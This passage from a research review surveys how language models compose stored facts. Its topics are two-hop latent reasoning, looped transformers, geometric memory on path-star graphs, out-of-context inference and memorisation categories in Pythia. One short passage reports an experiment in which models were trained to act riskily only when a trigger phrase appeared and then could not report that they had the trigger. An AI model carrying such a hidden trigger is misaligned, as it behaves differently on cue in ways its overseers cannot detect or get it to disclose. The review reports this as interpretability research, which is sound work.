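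Models also struggled in other tests. In *Omanic* (2026), models that had to answer directly got only about 60% of multi-hop questions right, even when they had answered all the single-hop questions correctly. In Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2026) reported that base models with up to 8 billion parameters could barely answer two-hop questions about birth years, even with the facts in the prompt. Only the largest model reached about 50%, and most of its advantage disappeared after 500 tokens of background text. The strongest models do much better on lookup tasks. *Think Fast* (2026) found that they could reliably track data over five or six hops without writing out the steps.

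### Two invented facts

It is hard to rule out every shortcut when testing a large model on real facts, because nobody can check everything it has read. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024, later revised) therefore taught models invented facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The test question was "In which city was Russ's spouse born?"

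The researchers made 693 such chains and worded each question in 30 ways. For 450 of the chains, the fine-tuning data included the two-hop question, answered both directly and step by step, so that the models could learn how to combine facts. For the other 243, it included only the single facts. The researchers then asked the models the two-hop questions about those chains.

Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o learned the individual facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out the steps. When they had to answer directly, all four did no better than chance. Llama and Qwen did not give the right city a higher probability than a city from another question, so there was no sign of partial success.

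One possible explanation is that the model stored the facts in the wrong order. If it stores Hay's birthplace in an early layer and Russ's marriage in a later one, then by the time it retrieves Hay, it has passed the layer with the birthplace. But a random order should be right for about half of the chains, giving an accuracy of about 50%. Balesni and colleagues also tried to force the right order in Llama by training only layers 0 to 12 on the marriages and only layers 12 to 24 on the birthplaces, but accuracy stayed close to chance.

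They also tried rewarding the model for representing the bridge in layer 10. It learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones, so the experiment doesn't show whether a correctly represented bridge would have been enough.

The models did succeed under three other conditions:

- The two facts always appeared in the same training document.
- The two facts were in the prompt, along with facts from ten other chains.
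- The first fact was invented but the second was real, and the model had learned it in pretraining.

The same-document result may not involve a bridge, because if Russ, Hay and Showing always appear together, a model can learn to predict Showing directly from Russ. When the facts are in the prompt, the model can use attention to read both without retrieving anything from its weights.

The third condition gives the best evidence that models can combine stored facts. The researchers taught Llama, for example, that the favourite programming language of a fictional person, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, is Scala. They then asked about Scala's creator or release year without naming the language. No existing text could link this person to the answer. Across 17 sets of facts, Llama got about 20% of these two-hop questions right. When asked about each fact separately, it answered correctly over 99% of the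 time for the invented facts and about 65% for the real ones, so it often failed to combine the two even when it knew both.

### Swapping Texas for California

A more direct test is to change the bridge inside the model and check whether the answer changes to match. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports this test on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, using the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin".

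The researchers trained a replacement for the model's MLP layers, made of more interpretable features. In this replacement, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The researchers then tested these links in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for saying a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for saying a capital made the model give answers that weren't capitals.

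The researchers then suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated California features taken from a matching prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". A stored link from Dallas to Austin can't explain this, because Dallas was still in the prompt.

The same prompt also activated a shortcut alongside the two-step route, so a model can use both at once. The experiment doesn't show how often the two-step route determines the answer in ordinary use. The interventions pushed features to values they wouldn't normally have, and replacing Texas with something other than a US state sometimes required a stronger push. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

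### Finding the bridge too late

The evidence so far shows that models can use a bridge but often fail to. One reason may be that too few layers remain once the model has found it. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) investigated this with questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. They excluded a question if the model still answered correctly when part of it was removed, as in "The spouse of Imagine is".

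The researchers read each hidden state by inserting it into a different prompt that makes the model name and describe an entity. For the questions that Llama 2 7B answered correctly, the bridge entity (Lennon in the example) became readable at the corresponding position ("Imagine") in 56% of cases, on average at layer 8.9 of 32. The answer became readable at the last position in 73% of cases, on average at layer 16.2. In the other five models, the bridge also became readable before the answer. In most of them, it appeared later for questions the model got wrong.

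If the model identifies Lennon in a late layer, the remaining layers may not contain the fact about his wife, even though earlier layers do. Biran and colleagues tested this with a method they call back-patching. They took questions that a model answered wrongly even though it had stored both facts, saved a hidden state from a later layer, and ran each question again with that state inserted at an earlier layer. Layers the model had already passed could then process the intermediate result.

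Back-patching corrected 32% to 66% of the errors, depending on the model and the position. This is an upper estimate, because a question counted as corrected if any pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has 496 possible pairs. The result still shows that many failures don't come from missing facts.

### A second copy of each fact

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, found a similar problem in small transformers. Training the models from scratch let them control which facts the models had combined before. They made up 2,000 entities with 20 facts each, and trained an 8-layer model on all 40,000 facts and many two-hop questions. They left 5% of the facts out of these questions, so the model saw those facts only by themselves.

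The model fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, but by then it had answered at most 9.2% of new two-hop questions correctly, even when they were about the other 95% of facts. Accuracy on these questions approached 100% only after about 50 times as much training. This long delay between fitting the training data and generalising is called grokking. The model never learned to combine the facts it had seen only by themselves, even after 2 million steps.

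Wang and colleagues traced the model's hidden states and found that the layers up to layer 5 retrieved the bridge and the layers above retrieved the second fact. The upper layers therefore need their own copy of any fact used as a second hop. Storing these copies can still take less storage than memorising every two-hop answer. With nine two-hop training questions for each of the 38,000 facts used in them, memorising everything separately would require about 382,000 items, while storing each individual fact twice would require at most 80,000. Training includes a pressure towards simpler solutions, which favours storing facts twice in the long run. But this pressure does not favour making an upper copy of a fact that is never needed as a second hop during training.

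More two-hop questions per fact made the model generalise sooner, which fits this explanation. With 18 questions per fact, it got 96.7% of new questions right before it had finished fitting the training data. In Balesni and colleagues' experiment, each bridge appeared in only one two-hop chain, so training may have favoured the general method too weakly for their models to learn it.

Wang and colleagues also trained a model to compare two entities, for example by age. This task also needs two facts, but the model can retrieve both at the same time in its lower layers. It learned to compare even entities whose facts it had seen only individually. The difficulty therefore seems to come from having to use one fact to find the other, rather than from needing two facts.

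Long training and this internal mechanism are less closely linked than the original study suggests. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) found that a model can show delayed generalisation without using the mechanism, and that the mechanism can also develop when there is no delay.

### What the upper layers learn

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separated the two hops more carefully in a similar 8-layer model. The model eventually answered new questions whose first fact it had seen only by itself, though less reliably than questions made from two facts it had been trained to combine. When it had seen the second fact only by itself, its accuracy stayed near chance.

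They explain this by what the upper layers learn from single facts. When the model learns that Spielberg was born in 1946, the lower layers can retrieve the year from his name, so the upper layers only have to turn it into an output. In the question about *Jaws*, the upper layers instead receive a representation of Spielberg and have to retrieve the year themselves. For single facts, a simple linear formula could predict the final hidden state almost perfectly from the one at layer 5, but it did noticeably worse for two-hop questions, where the upper layers had more to do.

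To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained only the upper layers on the neglected facts, using hidden states instead of words as input. Accuracy on the failing questions rose substantially, even though this training included no two-hop questions. This result is compatible with Wang and colleagues' explanation, since the extra training could have given the upper layers the missing copy of these facts. It also adds the requirement that the copy work with a hidden state as input.

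### Answers that appear before the bridge

Both explanations assume that the model finds the bridge before the answer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, questioned this by studying longer chains of real facts in GPT-J and Llama 3 8B. They used the same reading method as Biran and colleagues, on questions the models answered correctly. The table shows the average layer at which each entity first became readable in Llama, which has 32 layers:

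| Length of chain | First bridge, at the subject | Answer, at the last position |
|---|---|---|
| Two hops | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| Three hops | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| Four hops | 5.6 | 4.2 |

The order was as expected at two hops, but at four the answer was readable before even the first bridge. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't always work through a chain hop by hop. They suggest that early layers recall many related entities at once, at several positions, and that attention in later layers selects among them. Shortcuts would then be cases where early recall largely determines the answer.

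An early answer could also be a guess. The last words of a question often narrow the options to something like a language or a country, and the model may represent a common one before it has processed the rest. A correct guess would look like inversion. Disturbing the early states near the end of the prompt did reduce the probability of the right answer, especially in GPT-J, but the effect was much weaker in Llama, where the inversion was clearest. The results show that order of appearance doesn't reliably show how a model answers long questions, but they don't rule out step-by-step retrieval.

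### Running the same layers twice

If the second hop fails because the upper layers lack a fact, one remedy is to run the lower layers again. A looped transformer does this by passing its hidden states through the same layers two or more times. It needs only one copy of each fact, because the layers that find the bridge in the first loop can use it in the second. Wang and colleagues found that sharing weights between layers helped their model with facts it had never combined, and Zhang and colleagues found that a looped model succeeded on every type of question they tested.

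There is good evidence that looped models can use bridges in order. In *When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?*, Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026) studied models trained to answer questions that required long chains of invented facts. The bridges became readable in the order of the chain. When the researchers replaced the part of a hidden state that represented one bridge with the part that represented another entity, the later bridges and the answer changed to match. When the replacement represented the same entity but came from a chain that began differently, the answer stayed the same in over 99.5% of cases. Because these models were trained on such long chains, the result doesn't show that ordinary language models work this way.

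In *DiscoLoop* (2026), a looped model still combined the facts imperfectly, even though it found the right bridge with a probability of almost 1 after the first loop. The study therefore tried giving the second loop the bridge in a form closer to an input word.

Zhang and Chen (2026) developed this idea further in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, using two separate groups of 500 entities, A and B, with ten facts per entity. They trained models on all 10,000 facts and on 10,000 two-hop questions about group A, then asked two-hop questions about group B, whose entities had never served as bridges in training.

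Zhang and Chen first tested a standard 8-layer transformer, a plain looped one and DiscoLoop. None of them ever answered more than 1.2% of the questions about group B correctly. Looped models had succeeded in earlier work, but their training included more two-hop questions per single fact. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) used nearly seven, while Zhang and Chen used two, and four in a further test.

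Zhang and Chen's own looped models, called Baton, convert the bridge back into an input word between the loops. After the first loop, the model has a probability q(v) for each token v. It averages the tokens' input vectors e(v), weighted by these probabilities:

slot = Σᵥ q(v) e(v)

If the model assigns 90% probability to Spielberg and 10% to George Lucas, the slot contains 0.9 times Spielberg's vector plus 0.1 times Lucas's. The second loop can use this mixture almost as if Spielberg's name were in the prompt, so the process resembles thinking, except that the model doesn't write anything down.

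When the researchers trained the models to predict only the answers, two of the three Baton variants got nearly all the questions about group B right:

| Variant | Answers only: peak | Answers only: end of training | Every token: peak | Every token: end of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baton-H | 100% | At least 96% | 0% | 0% |
| Baton-Q | 85% | 29% | 69% | 12% |
| Baton-Q₀ | 99% | 99% | 78% | 49% |

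Zhang and Chen propose that a model must meet three conditions. Both hops must use the same computation that answers questions about single facts. The second hop must receive the bridge in the form of an input word. The model must also be unable to copy an answer from the first loop, because copying would give it less practice at retrieving facts in the second. Baton-Q allows such copying for single facts. When the researchers blocked it, accuracy at the end of answer-only training rose from 29% to 80%.

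They predicted that Baton-Q₀ would fail if the slot contained the bridge as a hidden state instead of an input word. It did, with a final accuracy of at most 3% on group B, even though it still identified the right bridge for at least 99.9% of questions. Balesni and colleagues had suspected the same problem in larger models. Training on "Russ is married to Hay" teaches a model to represent Hay as something to output, while training on Hay's birthplace teaches it to use Hay's name as an input. This could also explain why storing the facts in the right order of layers didn't help, though nobody has tested that in those models.

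### An ability that rises and then declines

Ordinary pretraining trains a model to predict every token, not only answers, and this stops Baton-H from working. In the format of Zhang and Chen's data, the question about *Jaws* would be "Jaws's director's birth year is". Baton-H has to work out the bridge, "Spielberg", at the second "'s", but ordinary training teaches it to predict "birth year" there. When the researchers removed this one training target, peak accuracy rose from 0% to 93%, but accuracy then fell to 6% by the end of training.

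Baton-Q₀ avoids the problem by computing the bridge in a separate stream that doesn't have to predict the next token. But under ordinary training it also lost some of its ability after peaking, and its final accuracy ranged from 14% to 86% across six runs.

At the end of training, the model still answered every question about a single fact in group B correctly, so it had retained the facts. In nearly all runs, it also still found the right bridge for at least 86% of the two-hop questions. Giving it the correct bridge raised accuracy by at most 18 percentage points, so the decline was mainly in the second hop.

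One possible cause is that the model memorises which questions appear in its training data. In the training text, a second relation sometimes follows the description of an entity in group A, but never one in group B. To test this, Zhang and Chen replaced the next tokens used as training targets with probabilities that treated both groups alike. This raised average peak accuracy to 93%, but accuracy still fell to 58% by the end. With these targets, accuracy stayed at 99% to 100% only when they also stopped training the model to predict the other words in two-hop sentences.

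The researchers don't know why predicting those words damages the second hop. Their models had only a few million parameters and were trained on a single sentence format. Accuracy also declined somewhat in answer-only training when the models used another common way of encoding word positions. It is therefore uncertain whether the same happens in large language models. If it does, a model could learn to combine facts and then lose that ability before pretraining ends, so a test at the end could miss it.

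## Relations that no training text stated

Models often fail to use one stored fact to find another. But *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes trained models that could find the start of a long path after seeing its links only one at a time. The paper's experiments give the clearest evidence for geometric memory, in which a model stores facts in the arrangement of its learned vectors.

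### Finding the start of a path

A path-star graph looks like a wheel without its rim. Many paths of equal length lead outwards from a central node, the root, without meeting again. The node at the end of each path is its leaf. Each node is labelled with an arbitrary number, so the label doesn't indicate the node's position.

The model trains on two kinds of example. In edge examples, it receives a node and must output an adjacent one, and together these examples cover every edge of the graph in both directions. In path examples, it receives a leaf and must output the whole path from the root to that leaf. Training includes path examples for 75% of the leaves. The researchers test the model on the remaining leaves, whose paths it has seen only as separate edges.

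The hard step is choosing the first node after the root, because a graph with 10,000 paths has 10,000 candidates and only one leads to the given leaf. After that, the model only has to keep moving outwards.

The graphs had 5,000 or 10,000 paths, each with 5 to 10 nodes including the root. On graphs of up to about 50,000 nodes, a 12-layer transformer and Mamba, a model that doesn't use attention, both reached accuracies as high as 100% on unseen paths. Both still succeeded when the researchers trained them to predict only the first node of each path, so they could learn to find it without being trained to predict the later nodes.

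Models do much worse when the graph is in the prompt. In the original version of the task, by Bachmann and Nagarajan, every prompt lists the edges of a new graph, and transformers choose a path at random even when there are only two. One likely reason is that the model has time to arrange the vectors for a graph's nodes when the graph stays the same throughout training. In the two-hop tests, by contrast, models did better with the facts in the prompt.

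### Two ways to score a link

Let φ(u) be the vector for node u. With associative memory, the model scores v as a neighbour of u with φ(u)ᵀWφ(v), where the matrix W stores the edges and the node vectors are arbitrary keys. With geometric memory, the score is just φ(u)ᵀφ(v), so the vectors have to store the edges.

Suppose a root R has one long path, R–A–B–C, and one short path, R–D. (A real path-star graph has paths of equal length, but that would take more nodes.) The five nodes form a line: C, B, A, R, D. For associative memory, we give each node a vector perpendicular to all the others, so that adjacent nodes score 1 and all other pairs score 0. For geometric memory, we space the vectors evenly around a half circle:

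C = (1, 0), B = (0.71, 0.71), A = (0, 1), R = (−0.71, 0.71), D = (−1, 0)

| Node | Steps from C | Associative score with C | Geometric score with C |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| A | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| R | 3 | 0 | −0.71 |
| D | 4 | 0 | −1 |

Both methods store all four edges correctly, because each node's neighbours score higher than any other nodes. (With geometric memory, a node scores highest with itself, which the model has to suppress.) But only the geometric scores show which neighbour of the root leads to C. A scores higher than D, although no edge connects C to either. The associative scores for A and D are both 0.

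With associative memory, the model would have to work back from C to B, then from B to A, and so on. A transformer can represent such a chain of lookups, but the chain is hard to learn when training rewards only the final answer. A chain with one wrong step does no better than a random one, so gradient descent gets no signal from a chain that is nearly right. The number of possible chains also grows exponentially with path length.

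Noroozizadeh and colleagues offer this as an intuition and haven't proved it for their task. But they found that a transformer with its node vectors frozen at random values couldn't learn the task in 50,000 passes through the data. In the models that succeeded, the vector for a leaf was closer to the vector for the first node of its own path than to those for the first nodes of other paths, even when the path was unseen. Such a model can find the right first node in one step by comparing vectors.

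### Why the outcome is puzzling

Both kinds of memory fit the edges, so it isn't obvious why training tends to produce the geometric one. The researchers consider four explanations and argue that none is sufficient.

A similar arrangement also appeared in models trained only on edges, without the path examples that might force a model to represent whole paths. When the researchers then trained such a model to find first nodes, it briefly reached high accuracy on unseen paths before its performance collapsed.

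The model seems to have enough room for a lookup table. By Nichani and colleagues' estimate, an MLP layer in a model with vectors of 384 numbers could store roughly 384², or 147,000, associations. A graph with 50,000 edges needs 100,000, one for each direction of each edge. In tests on tiny graphs, models could store every edge associatively when their node vectors were frozen, but formed a geometry when the vectors could change.

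Gradient descent can find a lookup table faster than a geometry. On tiny graphs, a wide model with frozen vectors learned a lookup table in two steps, while the geometry took 100 steps or more to form. The geometry is also not clearly more compact. A lookup table needs space in proportion to the number of edges and a geometry in proportion to the number of nodes, and a path-star graph has almost equal numbers of both.

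How geometric a network's memory becomes depends on the training settings. With larger initial vectors and a low learning rate, a small network stored a ring of nodes associatively. Raising the learning rate or adding weight decay made its memory more geometric.

### Where the geometry comes from

To study the geometry separately, Noroozizadeh and colleagues used a simpler model based on Node2Vec, a method for turning the nodes of a graph into vectors. This model has no matrix W, so it can't store an ordinary lookup table. After training, its vectors lay mostly along a few eigenvectors of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix calculated from its edges. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, here one per node, that multiplying by the matrix only rescales. These few eigenvectors change gradually from node to node, so they describe the overall shape of the graph. For the five-node line, one common version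 of the Laplacian has an eigenvector with the values 1, 0.71, 0, −0.71 and −1, which are the first coordinates of the vectors in the example.

These broad directions also carry information about distant nodes. Let M be a matrix with a 1 for every pair of adjacent nodes and a 0 for every other pair. Then M⁴ gives the number of four-step routes between any two nodes, and its eigenvalues (the factors by which a matrix rescales its eigenvectors) are those of M raised to the fourth power. On the five-node line, the two largest eigenvalues of M are about 1.73 and 1. In M⁴ they become 9 and 1, so the broadest pattern dominates much more.

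The most negative eigenvalue, −1.73, also becomes 9. Its eigenvector alternates in sign along the line. Some of the trained transformers had a similar zigzag arrangement, with adjacent nodes far apart and nodes two steps apart close together. Adding an edge from each node to itself usually removed the zigzag.

In the simple model, each training step changes the vectors by multiplying them by a matrix that starts close to the negative of the Laplacian. This shrinks patterns that differ sharply between neighbours. The broad patterns survive because the matrix soon stops affecting them. A partial proof and measurements on small graphs support this account. The account explains what the geometry looks like, but not why a transformer learns it instead of a lookup table. The simple model's vectors were also more orderly than a transformer's, so the researchers conjecture that transformers mix the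 two kinds of memory.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to language. On the large graphs, the models needed to be trained on every edge in both directions, whereas text often states a fact in only one order. A model trained only on outward edges struggled to trace paths in either direction. A model trained only on inward edges could trace some paths from leaf to root, but not from root to leaf. On tiny graphs, models formed a geometry without needing both directions. The data was also purely symbolic, with one token per node and no sentences. Many real facts, such as the capitals of France and Japan, don't depend on each other, so a lookup table explains their recall well enough.

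### Storing a subject's attributes in its vector

The edges of a path-star graph all represent the same relation, but facts involve different relations. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) propose that a subject's vector can hold all of the subject's attributes, and that a small MLP selects the one that matches the relation in the prompt.

Suppose there are two relations, birthplace and field of work, and that the code for Warsaw is (1, −1) and the code for physics is (1, 1). Marie Curie's vector is then (1, −1, 1, 1), with one block for each relation. For each number v in a block, the MLP calculates:

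max(0, v − f) − max(0, −v − f)

The value of f is 0 for the relation in the prompt and at least 2 for every other relation. When f is 0, the result is v. When f is 2 or more, both terms are 0, because v is either 1 or −1. For a question about Curie's birthplace, the MLP therefore keeps (1, −1), the code for Warsaw, and removes the code for physics, without needing any information about Curie.

Ravfogel and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer can store R relations for N subjects this way if its vectors have d = 6R log₂N + 1 dimensions. With 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, d is 1,153, and doubling the number of subjects adds only 96. The MLP can be similarly small. But the model stores the facts in the table of vectors instead of the MLP, and it needs a separate vector for every subject, so the total number of parameters isn't much lower than with associative memory.

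To see whether training finds such a solution, the researchers trained one-layer models on random facts about 4,096 subjects. With 16 relations, vectors of 128 numbers were enough for perfect recall, compared with 512 when the subjects' vectors were frozen at random values. With eight relations, the vector size needed grew with the logarithm of the number of subjects when the vectors could change. It grew roughly in proportion to the number of subjects when the vectors were frozen and the MLP's width was fixed. For each relation, a linear formula could read the right attribute from the learned vectors almost perfectly, even for subjects not used to fit the formula.

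The strongest evidence for the selector comes from replacing all the facts. The researchers froze a trained model and gave every subject new random attributes. They then used the linear formulas in reverse to calculate, for each subject, a vector containing its new attributes. The frozen MLP recalled many of the new facts. If the MLP had stored the old facts itself, its accuracy on the new ones should have been near chance.

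When the vectors were too small, with only 48 numbers each for 16 relations, accuracy was 59%, and 84% of the wrong answers were another attribute of the same subject, compared with 0.37% expected by chance. The model had apparently found the right subject's attributes but couldn't separate them. With frozen vectors and similar accuracy, only 39% of errors were of this kind.

### Chains of relations, with and without thinking

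A vector that holds Curie's own attributes doesn't hold those of her husband or her birthplace. To answer chains of k relations immediately, the model could store in each subject's vector the answer to every possible chain. With 16 relations and four hops, there are 65,536 chains. Alternatively, it could keep the vectors small and use a large MLP as a lookup table at each hop. Ravfogel and colleagues show that writing out the intermediate answers avoids both costs:

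| Method | Layers | Numbers per vector | MLP width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer, facts in the MLPs | k | O(k + log N + log R) | O(NR) |
| Immediate answer, chains in the vectors | k | O(Rᵏ log N + k) | O(Rᵏ log N) |
| With thinking | 1 | O(R log N + k) | O(R log N) |

They also prove that a model that answers immediately can't avoid this kind of trade-off, though their bound is loose for vectors of intermediate size. Thinking helps because writing a name lets the model use that name's vector at the next step. The Baton models did much the same when they converted the bridge back into an input word between loops.

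In experiments with 2,048 subjects and vectors of 256 numbers, models that wrote out each step answered chains of up to four hops almost perfectly, even with 16 relations. Without written steps, accuracy fell sharply as the chains grew longer and the number of relations increased. The comparison favours writing out steps, because these models had only one layer, while both immediate methods in the table use k layers. The models that wrote out their steps were also trained on each intermediate answer.

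In the path-star results, a model could skip several steps by comparing two vectors because a leaf's vector only has to identify one path. When every relation is random, however, each chain can lead to an unrelated entity, so no compact arrangement of vectors could cover them all. Geometric memory should therefore help most with facts that share an overall structure, such as positions on a map or in a family tree.

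Ravfogel and colleagues also looked for attributes in the hidden states of five pretrained models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B. They trained a linear probe for each relation to predict the answer's first token from the subject's hidden state. At the best layer, the probes ranked the right token first for 58% to 66% of facts about people and 33% to 46% of facts about films. On a separate set of facts that three of the models knew, the probes got 53% to 55% right, compared with 14% to 18% for always choosing the most common answer.

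The attributes were usually easier to read in later layers than in the input vectors. This fits the enrichment step that Geva and colleagues described. But the evidence is only correlational and doesn't show that these models use their MLP layers as selectors.

### Naming a city from its distances

A model can also infer something that its training data implies only across many examples. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances and directions between known cities and an unnamed "City 50337". One distance places the city somewhere on a large circle, but several identify it as Paris. The researchers then asked the model for the city's name, its country or a common food there, without including distances in the prompt or letting it reason first.

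They used five tasks of this kind:

| Task | One training example | What the model has to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Locations | The distance from City 50337 to Sydney | The city is Paris |
| Coins | The results of flipping a named coin | It lands heads 70% of the time |
| Functions | A named function turns 19 into 6 | It divides by 3 and rounds down |
| Mixture of Functions | Inputs and outputs, with no function named | The functions are x − 1 and 3x |
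| Parity Learning | Whether a sum of unknown 0s and 1s is odd | The value of each unknown |

The first task replaced the names of five cities (Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos) with codenames. For each codename, the models were fine-tuned on about 5,000 examples giving its distance, with some random error added, to cities at least 2,000 km away. The fine-tuned models predicted distances to other faraway cities with an average error of 283 km, but did worse for nearby ones. When asked for the hidden city's name, country and food, they gave the right answer more often than they gave that same answer for a different codename. This comparison rules out success from simply naming famous cities.

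GPT-3.5 beat the baselines on all five tasks. On the functions task, it could define functions and calculate their inverses, although training had included neither kind of question. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the four tasks where the researchers compared them. But performance was unreliable, and the models never learned some of the functions. Smaller models had particular trouble with complex structures.

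Putting examples in the prompt instead worked less well on every task, and failed almost completely for locations, coins and parity. But the prompts contained at most 200 examples, compared with thousands in training, and the model wasn't allowed to reason about them, so the result doesn't show that training is generally better for combining clues.

### One added direction

Fine-tuning may not have to teach a model much to produce this behaviour. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) repeated the locations and functions tasks with Gemma 3 12B. They also tested models trained to choose either risky or safe options, and these models could later describe their own attitude to risk.

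They used LoRA, a method that leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. When they applied LoRA to the MLP in a single layer, it added almost the same direction to the hidden state whatever the text was about. They then trained a single vector to add to the hidden state, without LoRA. For locations and functions, they added it only at the tokens of the codename. The vector worked as well as LoRA or better.

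Wang and colleagues suggest that, before fine-tuning, the model already represents the relevant concept, such as Tokyo or caution, and uses it to answer many kinds of question. Fine-tuning would then only have to find a direction that activates the concept. If a codename activates the concept of Tokyo, the model could also connect the codename to Japan and sushi without further training on either.

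The evidence for what the directions mean is mixed. For the safe model, the logit lens gave words such as "cautious" and "lowering" in several languages, but the directions for cities and functions had no clear meaning. The vector barely resembled the difference between the hidden states of the codename and the real name, although it should if it simply turned one into the other. Separate training runs also produced quite different vectors. Several directions may therefore have the same effect.

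The kind of fine-tuning also matters. Models trained with LoRA in every layer almost never succeeded on questions about the hidden cities and functions, which the researchers attribute to overfitting. In another task, they trained models to act riskily only when a trigger phrase appeared. The models learned this almost perfectly with either LoRA or a single vector, but they couldn't report that they had a trigger.

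### Recognising a chatbot from its replies

A model can also use examples in the prompt to infer which description from its training applies. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 300 questions and answers about three invented chatbots. Pangolin always replies in German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The training data described these habits but contained no examples of them. The researchers then gave the models a conversation with replies in one of these styles and asked them for their name and behaviour.

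After one or more German replies, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time. It already did so 49% of the time without any replies, so the German text strengthened an existing tendency. The model couldn't reliably identify Axolotl or Albatross, and replies full of vowels made it less likely to call itself Axolotl. GPT-4o mini failed with all three names. Both models were better at describing the behaviour than at naming the chatbot.

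The descriptions also affected later learning. The researchers trained GPT-4o over seven rounds on replies in which more and more words began with vowels. A version already trained on the chatbot descriptions began 50% of its words with vowels after four rounds, while an ordinary version needed seven. The former also called itself Axolotl more often at first, but did so less often after the second round, perhaps because it was forgetting the description.

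Imran and colleagues propose two possible mechanisms but test neither. The model might infer "replies in German" from the examples and then retrieve the matching name, in a two-hop process. Or training might have placed the name and the description close together, so that activating one also activates the other.

### Why scattered clues can succeed where two facts fail

In Balesni and colleagues' experiment, models couldn't combine the invented facts that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in Showing. Two differences between the experiments may explain why a model can identify Paris from thousands of distances but can't combine two simple statements.

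One difference is what training rewards. If the codename activates the concept of Paris, every example about the city's distance from another city becomes easier to predict. Linking Russ to Showing doesn't make it easier for the model to learn that Russ is married to Hay, so training on the two separate statements doesn't reward that link.

The other is that the model already knows a lot about Paris. Once training has linked the codename to Paris, the model needs only a fact from pretraining to say which country the city is in. Balesni and colleagues' models also had some success when the second fact came from pretraining. The Pangolin result partly fits this pattern, since GPT-4o already recognised German. But GPT-4o failed with Axolotl, even though it could presumably already recognise vowels too.

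This explanation is a conjecture, because the experiments also differed in many other ways, including the models and the amount of data. Noroozizadeh and colleagues suggest other reasons for failures in ordinary language, such as learning facts in only one direction or doing too little computation before answering. An experiment could separate these explanations by hiding a city that the model knew only from a few invented facts. If existing knowledge is what matters, the model should still learn to predict the distances but have much more trouble answering other questions about the city.

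## What triggers word-for-word recitation

Researchers usually measure recitation with a prefix test, in which they give the model the start of a passage from its training data and check whether it continues with exactly the text that came next. The start and the continuation are usually 50 tokens each. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) points out that most studies require an exact match, so a single changed comma counts as a failure.

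### Frequent, patterned and rare passages

In *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024) used a shorter version of the test, in which Pythia models had to continue the first 32 tokens of a passage with the exact next 32. They sorted all the passages that the models continued correctly. Pythia's training data is public, so they could count how often each continuation appeared in it.

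"Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect" sorts memorised passages into three categories. A passage counts as recitation, a narrower use of the word than usual, if its continuation appeared at least six times in the training data. If the continuation appeared less often but the passage followed a simple pattern of repeated text or rising numbers, it counts as reconstruction. All other memorised passages count as recollection.

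| Category | Example (copies in the data) | Passages, 70M model | Passages, 12B model | Share, 12B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recitation | A Bible passage listing 12,000 people from each tribe (7) | 362,550 | 1,566,369 | 83.7% |
| Reconstruction | The numbers from 181 to 202 (2) | 30,430 | 55,114 | 2.9% |
| Recollection | A legal list of factors in a child custody case (2) | 18,468 | 249,733 | 13.3% |

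The shares in the table come from the paper's counts. For the 12B model, the paper gives 84.56%, 4.10% and 11.34%, which don't match those counts. It also describes a sudden rise in reconstruction late in training, but the counts show no such rise.

Larger models gain most on rare text. The largest model reproduced 13.5 times as many rare passages as the smallest, compared with 4.3 times as many frequent ones and 1.8 times as many patterned ones. Even a small model can therefore continue most simple patterns.

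Prashanth and colleagues also tested which properties predict that a model will memorise a passage. Extra copies made memorisation more likely for rare passages, but made little difference once a passage had six copies. Rare passages were less likely to be memorised if they contained unusual tokens. Except in patterned passages, an unpredictable opening made memorisation more likely, perhaps because such an opening usually has only one continuation and so identifies the passage. In the associative-memory picture, the opening would be a key that overlaps little with other keys. However, the paper's introduction links recitation to predictable openings, so the finding about openings is uncertain.

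Some of the passages classed as rare may not be rare. Many are legal or biblical texts, and the researchers suggest that the model has memorised small differences between versions, such as two translations of the same verse. Others follow patterns that the rules missed, such as code that defines a function numbered 5 and then the same function numbered 6.

### Guessing and recalling a passage

In *Guess or Recall?*, Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025) tested whether these categories correspond to different processes inside the model. They recorded how strongly each token in a passage attended to each earlier one, at every layer of three Pythia models. They then trained small neural networks, of a kind often used for images, to identify a passage's category from these attention patterns. If two categories involve different uses of attention, the networks should be able to tell them apart.

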